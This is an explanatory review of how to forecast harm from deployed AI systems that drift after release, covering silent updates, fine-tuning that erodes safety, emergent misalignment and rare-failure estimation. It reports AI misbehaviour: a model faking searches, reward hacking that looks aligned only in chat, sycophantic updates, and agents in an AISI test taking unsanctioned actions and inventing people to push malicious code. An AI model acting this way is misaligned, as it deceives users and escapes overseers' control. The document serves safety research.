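# Forecasting the risk of deployed AI systems that change after release

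## What is being forecast, and why an estimate made at release goes out of date

A risk forecast for an AI system is an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm over a coming period of use, and how severe that harm would be. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, take many of their safety measurements before release. The product then stays in use for weeks or months, during which the developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, while users make requests that nobody tested. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that tests before release give only a limited view of such a product, because many of its most consequential behaviours emerge after deployment.

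Regulators already ask for such estimates. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, but does not specify which methods qualify (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

### Risk, exposure and period

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, take their definition of risk from a US military safety standard: a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. A mishap is an event, or a series of events, that results in harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, add the element of time. They define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified time horizon, which for a list of possible outcomes ω comes to

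R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

where L(ω) is the size of the harm in that outcome and p(ω) its probability.

A single expected value can hide differences in probability and severity. A system that causes a thousand harms of size 1 has an expected harm of 1,000, and so does a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a harm of size 1,000,000. Few people would manage these systems the same way, so it is safer to report probability and severity separately.

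The probability also depends on exposure, meaning the amount of use over which harm could occur. OpenAI's researchers give a real rate to work with. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often the model GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. A person who holds 1,000 such conversations has roughly a 30% chance of meeting the behaviour at least once, if the conversations are independent. A service that handles a million should expect about 352 cases. (This is a misbehaviour rate, the share of conversations in which a defined unwanted behaviour occurs. Most faked searches probably hurt nobody, and a forecast of harm needs a further estimate of how often they do.)

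Exposure matters most for rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about one in ten). Over 100 million real conversations, the same failure should happen about ten times.

"How risky is this model?" therefore has no answer as it stands. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), whose title abbreviates the engineering standard "as low as reasonably practicable", makes the dependence on use explicit. It weights the impact of each output by the probability of the situation and by the probability of that output in that situation:

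R = Σₛ Pr(s) · Σₒ Pr(o | s) · I(s, o)

Here s is a situation, o is an output and I is the impact. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 2 in every 1,000 medical questions and is otherwise harmless. With identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), it would give 2 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations on a coding site where 1% of conversations are medical, and 80 on a health site where 40% are.

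Risk also depends on what people do with the answers. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats risk as something that arises from deploying a system for a specific question. It asks how much weight the system's output carries beside other evidence and what follows from an error, including whether someone can detect it before it does damage. A clinician who checks each answer lowers the risk without changing the model. An answerable question would be how many dangerous answers patients on the health site will act on between October and December, with the present instructions and tools.

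### The layers of a deployed system

The forecast covers the deployed system, meaning the model and its instructions, filters, tools, routing and users. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release into three layers.

At the model layer, the weights change. A provider may train the model further, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision to reduce computation (quantization).

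The system layer consists of the components and settings around the model's weights. It includes the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the provider places before the user's words, the classifiers that block or flag content, and the retrieval component that fetches documents for the model to read. It also includes access to tools, the routing rules that determine which model handles a request, and the amount of computation that the provider allows for each answer. Changing any of these can alter behaviour even if the weights are the same as when they were tested.

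The surface layer is the product through which people use the model. A chatbot and a programming interface with the same model name can behave differently, and a provider can switch models in the middle of a session.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides the system differently and includes the authority delegated to it and the human oversight around it, both of which are easy to overlook. An assistant that can only read a mailbox and one that can also send and delete mail may run on the same model and be equally likely to misread a request, but only the second can send or delete mail by mistake as a result.

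The way people use a system can also change without any action by the provider. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates across OpenAI's GPT-5 releases. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although the reverse was true for the categories with the largest swings. They caution that OpenAI also revised system prompts during those periods, so the variation cannot all be attributed to changes in use. Whatever the cause, re-estimating risk only when a new model comes out would miss changes that occur between releases.

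Drift is any change in a system's behaviour over time, whatever its cause. Outsiders often cannot tell what caused it. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for a change in behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. They examined nine companies that offer their own models through programming interfaces and found that none published enough for an outsider to match a response to the safety evaluation of the system that produced it. The model name used in the interface does not reliably identify the underlying version. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while moving it through several underlying versions.

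An estimate made at release is conditional on a configuration and a pattern of use, and it loses support as they change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes that an update requires re-examining only those links in the supporting argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it alters. For example, a new retrieval index calls for fresh evidence about answers that depend on retrieved documents, but the definitions of the test tasks and the scoring rules can often stay the same. When the tested build has changed materially, claims about its outputs need new evidence. Results from an earlier model do not apply by default just because frequent releases make retesting burdensome.

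### The two-stage forecast

One response is to plan for revision from the start with a two-stage forecast. Forecasters first make a baseline estimate from the evidence available at release. They later revise it by reviewing the modifiable factors (features of the system or its use that can change and that plausibly raise or lower risk) and then adjusting for observed change.

The design comes from the assessment of people who may reoffend. In *Violence Risk Assessment*, Douglas and Skeem separated a person's risk status, which rests largely on unchanging facts, from the changeable factors that assessors need to identify and monitor. An Oregon supervision rule reproduced in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) uses both static (unchanging) and dynamic (changeable) factors in an ongoing assessment.

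In an invented example, a shop is about to release an AI customer assistant. Its tests suggest that the assistant will promise refunds against company policy in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The shop expects 600,000 conversations over the next three months, so its baseline estimate is 120 such promises.

Next, the shop's staff review what could change in the quarter and write it down: the supplier's next model version, their own prompt, the holiday traffic, and a planned tool that would let the assistant pay refunds itself. For each factor, they record whether it would raise or lower the risk and how they would notice the change.

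After a month and 200,000 conversations, the shop has revised the prompt once. Staff check a sample of 50,000 conversations and find 16 wrongful promises, or 32 per 100,000. For the remaining 400,000 conversations, the baseline rate predicts 80 wrongful promises and the observed rate predicts 128. Weighting the two equally gives 104. Staff could reasonably give the baseline more weight, since at that rate a sample of this size would contain 16 or more cases about one time in twenty by chance. They could also reasonably give the observed rate more weight, since the prompt did change. Adding the refund tool would make each wrongful promise cost more, even if the rate stayed the same, because the assistant could then pay out money.

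### Four terms for judging a forecast

The **base rate** is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant group of cases, before considering the details of any particular case. When the base rate is low, individual alarms are hard to trust. Suppose 35 of every 100,000 conversations contain a misbehaviour, and an automatic checker catches 99% of those conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. For every 100,000 conversations, it will correctly flag about 35 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 3% of its flags are correct.

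**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. A forecast can get the direction of a change right and still be badly calibrated. If a forecaster gives each of 50 deployments a 10% chance of an incident this month, about five should have one. Fifteen would mean that the forecaster had underestimated the risk by a factor of three. Predicted and observed rates can be compared directly. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of the faked-search behaviour per 100,000 conversations and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

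**Discrimination** is the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones. It is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the bad outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two deployments with incidents had scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and three without incidents had scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a deployment that had an incident with one that didn't. Five of those pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin any calibration the scores had.

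Comparing a model's AUC with and without changeable factors is also a way to test whether they improve a forecast. In *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital*, a model of violence among patients had an AUC of 0.77 with the changeable factors and 0.75 without them, a small gain. However, *Changes in Dynamic Risk Factors Predict Short-Term Institutional Violence* reports that changes in such factors did predict violence after controlling for static ones.

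The **no-change forecast** predicts that the next period or version will have the same rate as the last. It takes no effort, and any more elaborate method should beat it. Suppose the last version misbehaved in 20 of 100,000 conversations and the next one does so in 22. The no-change forecast missed by 2, while a method that predicted 30 correctly predicted an increase but missed by 8. Williams and colleagues compared their own method with the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4. Their method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour but no better on the overall score, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed since the previous model.

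### Forecasting a rate and detecting a breach

Much of the technical work on deployed systems addresses a problem related to forecasting: detecting that something has already gone wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues frame auditing as the statistical problem of monitoring whether a deployed system violates set constraints, such as a limit on unsafe outputs. Banerjee and Raju's review likewise describes recent monitoring methods as detecting whether risk has exceeded a threshold.

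Suppose the limit is 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations and the monthly rates have been 20, 30 and 40. A working alarm has correctly stayed silent, but a forecaster still has to estimate the rate for the fourth month. A straight line through the three points gives 50, the no-change forecast gives 40, and a planned fix to the filters might justify 25. The forecaster can't use the alarm to choose among these estimates, but can use the measurements that feed it. Detection therefore supplies evidence for the adjustment stage, but a team with an excellent detector may still have no estimate of next month's risk.

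### How little of the design anyone has tested on AI

No published study appears to have estimated an AI system's baseline risk, reviewed the modifiable factors, adjusted the estimate for observed change, and then scored the revised forecast against what happened. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus even on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

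In theory, *CENTRY* comes close to the full design. Banerjee and Raju start from prior estimates of the risk from a system's data, hardware and model. Their method predicts the system's next interaction, measures how improbable the actual interaction was under that prediction, and revises the three estimates accordingly. They prove several guarantees under stated assumptions, but say that nobody has yet validated the framework experimentally on large-scale AI systems or benchmark datasets. Their worked example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines, uses illustrative figures.

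Williams and colleagues scored predictions against real use, which is rare and valuable. For GPT-5.4, they froze the predictions before looking at the measurements from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Their analyses of three earlier releases were retrospective. They did not revise any of these predictions in response to changes observed during use. The work therefore provides evidence about baseline forecasts and about forecasting the effect of a planned change of model, but not about adjusting forecasts later. Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation at intervals or after particular events, because performance is likely to change once a system is in use. This procedure is meant to keep assurance current, but they do not test whether it makes forecasts more accurate. Testing this would require writing down a baseline forecast, logging each change,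 recording the revised forecast before the outcome was known, and comparing both forecasts with the no-change forecast.

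## How fine-tuning, updates and new uses change a system's risk

To use a log of changes, a forecaster needs to know roughly how much each kind of change has affected risk in the past. A deployed system can change because someone trains its model further, because the provider updates the product, or because people put the same weights to a new use. Researchers have run many controlled experiments on further training. They have mostly before-and-after comparisons for provider updates, and very little evidence on new uses that isolates the cause.

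### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that safety training adjusted, so it can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first worked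 about as well. Ordinary instruction datasets also weakened safety, though to a lesser extent. The researchers suggest that the new training may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

Newer models show the same weakness. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Before this fine-tuning, 0.3% to 9% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the model, and afterwards about 97% succeeded on all five. Fine-tuning on harmless data again did less damage, but it still raised harmfulness scores in several categories of request.

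The training method matters as well as the data. Goel and colleagues used the same 300 examples but penalised departures from the original model more heavily when an example looked risky, and the success rate was between 2% and 9%. The apparent damage also depends on the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.31 on another.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

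Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour with no obvious connection to the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and gave violent advice in reply to innocent questions.

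On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise at odds with what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When GPT-4.1, a later model, was fine-tuned, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In "Emergent Misalignment", fine-tuning language models on insecure code sometimes made them behave harmfully on unrelated tasks. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. A filter that looked only at the code therefore could not tell the damaging dataset from the harmless one. The models trained on the damaging dataset still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a forecaster who retested only refusals could have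 concluded that little had changed.

Later measurements on other models give a much wider range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a 2025 study by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. On average, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% for the same models without fine-tuning. That is a tenfold increase, but it amounts to about six extra misaligned answers per thousand. The rate in GPT-4o was about thirty times that of the fine-tuned open models.

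The same model can give different results from one training run to the next, so a company that fine-tunes and tests once sees only one of the possible outcomes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, using two random seeds (starting points for the random choices made in training) for most of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned with both seeds. Three other models became significantly more misaligned with only one seed, and five showed no significant increase with either. One of those five, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was slightly less misaligned than its secure-code counterpart with one of the seeds.

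Newer models may not be more susceptible to misalignment, despite the results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues observe that the effect is nearly absent in weaker models and clearest in the most recent ones, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found the lowest susceptibility in the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Among the other six, susceptibility did not consistently rise or fall with release date. Two of the eight models also lost more than five percentage points of capability during fine-tuning, so some of their apparent misalignment may have been incompetence.

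### Fine-tunes that people actually publish

Experiments like these use data chosen to cause trouble. Evidence from ordinary practice would give a more useful baseline, and Han and Takahashi (2026) come closer to that in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They took models that people had fine-tuned from two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and published on the Hugging Face model hub, and compared each with its original on 15 public benchmarks.

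On a 100-point safety score, the eight Llama derivatives were on average 4.9 points worse than the original, while the four Qwen derivatives were on average 0.7 points better. Individual results varied widely, from 17.5 points worse to 6.2 points better for Llama, and from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better for Qwen.

The Llama average should exclude the pretrained model from which Meta made the instruction-following version, because that model isn't a fine-tune of the instruction-following version. It has the largest loss in the panel, and without it the average falls to about 3.1 points. The panels also include models that their makers deliberately made unsafe. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented and varied models rather than a random sample, so neither average is a base rate for public fine-tunes.

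The Qwen results also show that a safety score can mislead when read alone. The derivative that gained 18.5 points on safety lost almost 30 on a measure of excessive refusal. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones. Whether this lowers risk depends on the use, because a medical assistant that refuses to explain a drug interaction can also hurt someone.

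The stated purpose of a fine-tune was a poor guide to its effect. Three of the models are labelled for function calling, which means sending well-formed requests to other software. One lost 5.7 points of safety, another lost 1.1, and the third was the Qwen model that gained 18.5. Han and Takahashi also measured how far the models' internal direction associated with refusal had turned during fine-tuning, but this was only weakly related to the overall loss across safety, cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability.

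### How far the training data predict the effect

If the label on a fine-tune predicts little, the individual training examples might predict more. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by the direction it would push the model's weights.

They first train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another on preferences for safe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. For a candidate example z, they then compute the change that one training step on it would make to each weight matrix m, and scale that change to length one. Call it uₘ(z). With dₘ and sₘ as the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also of length one, the score is

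score(z) = Σₘ [uₘ(z) · dₘ − uₘ(z) · sₘ]

If the step in one matrix has a component of 0.3 along the danger direction and 0.1 along the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.2 to the score. A high total means that training on the example moves the model more towards its harmful copy than towards its safe one.

To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, by score and drew five subsets of 1,000 examples each, ranging from the highest scores to the lowest. They fine-tuned a separate model on each subset and measured the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

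| Model trained | Highest scores | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Lowest scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B on Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, with scores computed on Qwen3-8B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained, with scores from adapter training | 10.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

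Qwen3-8B fulfilled between under 3% and 71% of harmful requests depending on which 1,000 Dolly examples it was fine-tuned on, although the examples contained nothing overtly harmful. The new method correctly predicted the order of the five subsets in 10 of 12 settings, while none of the five rival methods did so in more than one of six. One rival, which asks an existing safety-rating model to grade each example, separated the extremes nearly as well, with an average gap of 44 points between the top and bottom subsets, compared with 50 for the new method. The new method's more elaborate score mainly improves the ordering of the middle subsets.

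In the terms of the previous section, the scores discriminate well but nobody has calibrated them. The top-scoring subset led to 71% compliance in an 8-billion-parameter model and 29% in a larger relative, using scores from the same source. When the researchers trained all the weights at a tenth of the learning rate, instead of a small add-on called an adapter, it led to 11%. A developer could use the scores to decide which examples to drop. To predict next month's misbehaviour rate, the developer would still have to train the model and measure it. (Computing the scores also requires access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.)

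Safety may also decline unevenly during fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights at first moved quickly in the danger direction, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A straight line through the early scores would have badly underestimated the later loss. This pattern isn't universal, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly when fine-tuned on Alpaca.

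The effect of training data also depends on the model. According to Kaplan, Qwen 2.5 models changed relatively little when Betley's group trained them on insecure code, yet a different group found that bad medical advice made one of them misaligned. That group ranked training topics across six models and put bad medical advice and risky financial advice among the most damaging. Before training starts, a forecaster can therefore say that openly harmful data will probably do severe damage unless the training method guards against it, that harmless data may do some, and that certain topics and examples are suspect. But no one should rely on a predicted rate for a particular model without testing that model.

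### Updates by the provider

A company knows when it has fine-tuned a model, but provider updates reach customers who did not choose them and may not know about them.

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* analysed 143 changelogs (published lists of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It concluded that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so they may be based on a count of something other than changelogs.

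The 61.1% is best read as the share of updates that deserve a closer look, not the share that made models more dangerous. The analysts worked from descriptions of the updates, which they sorted into eight types. They then matched each type to the sources of systemic risk named in the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice. New features, greater capabilities and wider deployment all counted. One of their examples of an update that should trigger a full risk assessment is Google's launch of a Gemini app for iPhones, although an app can reach more people without any change in the model's responses. Forecasters can't use the figure to work out how far to move an estimate.

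The best-known harmful update is a change to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter the user. The Future Society repeats an example from CNN, in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you". We can't tell from one exchange how often this happened, but the change was plainly for the worse.

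Withdrawing a harmful update matters to a forecast as much as the update itself, because it limits exposure. Suppose an update triples the rate of some harmful reply and the provider reverses it after four days. Over a 90-day quarter with steady use, the expected number of these replies rises by about 9%. If the update had stayed in place all quarter, the number would have tripled. So a forecaster should ask how quickly the provider notices and reverses mistakes, as well as how often it makes them.

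A provider can also improve the behaviour that people test without improving the rest. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned during training to cheat on coding tasks to get reward, and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training in a chat format then made it look aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides a before-and-after measurement. Another AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models, starting from 14 opening prompts. Graders counted good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and weighted them by strength.

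Researchers tested the model served through the API as "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025, using prompts from the Spiral-Bench benchmark. They compared the results with a mid-August run by the benchmark's makers. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's API name had not changed.

A no-change forecast made in August would have been completely wrong here, although most people would welcome the change. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested over the same interval, behaved about the same in both months, so it is less likely that a difference in procedure between the two runs produced the whole reversal. The GPT-4o results of Kirgis and colleagues also count against their more sweeping conclusion that such rapid changes make work on safety testing practically worthless, since an August test of that model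 would still have been a good guide in October.

The comparison used only 14 prompts and a simulated user, and an AI model did the grading. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, and the version behind a model name containing "latest" may change. They note that the improvement in OpenAI's newer models followed lawsuits and intense criticism over chatbots that reinforced delusions. Such public pressure might help predict which behaviours a provider will work on next, although nobody seems to have tested this.

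### New uses of the same weights

A system's risk can change while its weights stay the same. More use raises the expected number of cases if the rate is constant, and a change in what people ask for, even one that looks trivial, can change the rate itself. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read, or as Python code. In some other models, the Python format revealed misalignment that the original questions had not. According to Kaplan, Dickson likewise found that asking for structured output doubled the rate of misaligned answers across the nine open models. A business that tests a fine-tuned model in conversation and later connects it to a database may make the same switch to structured output, with little reason to think it affects safety.

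A system's risk can also change when users hold longer conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over 20 turns when tested in ChatGPT. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often as the conversation went on, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often, with a peak near the end. A five-turn test would have missed these later changes. If users of GPT-4o began to hold longer conversations, more of their messages would come in the later turns, when it seldom suggested help.

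Kirgis and colleagues also compared how models behaved in ChatGPT and through the programming interface (API). GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the API version behaved better. OpenAI presents these API models in its documentation as a way to evaluate how the chat product behaves. Instructions and filters in the product may explain the gap, but outsiders can't confirm that the weights were identical. Whatever the cause, a baseline measured through one route needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

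The most detailed recent case involving added tools and internet access comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It let them use the internet and switched off the developers' classifiers for blocking cyber misuse.

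AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

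These counts show that the behaviour can happen. They do not show how much internet access or the missing classifiers contributed, because AISI describes no matching runs with the internet off or the classifiers on. An agent without a connection cannot message a stranger, but a forecaster would want to know how often a connected agent tries to message strangers with the usual filters in place, and the 122 runs do not measure this. OpenAI made a related point to Axios, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), saying that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

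The counts are hard to turn into a rate for two more reasons. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, which makes them weaker evidence about frequency than the same number of independent runs. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials.

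Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests, and it became more dangerous as the models became more capable. AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A review that covered only what had changed since the last test would have left out the internet connection.

### Systems that keep learning during use

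So far, each change to a model's weights has had a beginning and an end, at least for whoever made it, so a tester can in principle examine the model before and after. With continual learning, the model would update its weights from its interactions while people were using it, so testers would no longer have distinct before and after versions to compare.

Learning that changes a model's weights differs from the memory that chatbots already have. A chatbot that recalls a user's name looks up stored text and reads it along with the question, without changing its weights. If the stored text is harmful, someone can delete it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights as reliably.

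The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have good reasons for asking, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody attacked it or decided that it should. After six months, the results of its original refusal test no longer describe how it behaves. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the model could also learn from the tests and become better at passing them than at being safe.

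All of this is argument rather than measurement. The essay also says that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models as of January 2026 and may still be some way off. The closest evidence comes from the fine-tuning work, in which harmless examples did cumulative damage and safety in some models fell slowly at first and then quickly. If learning during use followed the same pattern, several months of reassuring measurements would be weak evidence about the next month.

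The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a deployed model may drift from the version that testers examined, with automatic re-evaluation once it crosses the limit. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned, and separating the components that hold safety behaviour from those that keep learning. It describes none of these as fully developed. A drift limit would need a measure of distance that tracks risk. Han and Takahashi found a weak relation between internal change and measured degradation, which suggests that such a measure will not be easy to find.

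## Estimating the baseline from tests made before release

A log of changes is useful only if there is a starting failure rate to adjust. Before release, a developer has to estimate that rate from test conversations. Even if no failures occur in testing, the true rate could be surprisingly high.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 test conversations at random from the expected use of a system, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

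(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) For 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million conversations. A service that handles a million conversations a day could have 300 failures a day, or 27,000 in a 90-day quarter, and still be consistent with the test results. It could also have none, so a forecaster who uses the bound as the expected rate may overestimate badly.

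Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in a deployment of N conversations, the developer needs about 3N tests with no failures.

Failures in this range occur. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asked a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. According to an AI judge, about 2.2 in every 10,000 replies directly encouraged the user to commit suicide. A test of 10,000 replies to that question would miss the behaviour about one time in ten.

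The bound also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it misses one failure in five, the 10,000 tests count as only 8,000, and the bound rises to 375 per million. Near-duplicate tests raise the bound too. If the 10,000 conversations are 100 small variations on each of 100 templates, and the variations don't affect the outcome, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

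The worst problem arises when the tests don't resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the test pool, such as long exchanges with a distressed user, and 5% of those fail. The true failure rate is then at least 500 per million, well above the upper bound estimated from the tests, and running more tests from the same pool would only lower that bound further.

### Measuring how close each prompt came to failure

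Counting failures discards information, because some prompts that got an acceptable reply may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much testing one reply per prompt can miss. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each, choosing the most likely word at every step, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

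Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden variation to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Among 100 queries the highest elicitation probability may be tiny, but among 100,000 queries from the same source it will usually be larger, and they found that it grows in a regular way. Their forecast takes four steps:

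1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate from their rank how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one.
3. Fit a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
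4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting back gives the forecast probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 3.4 for the one-in-10,000 query, 2.5 for one in 100,000 and 1.9 for one in a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 80 attempts, even though nobody would have expected to see it in the test.

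The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest of many random values tends under fairly general conditions towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

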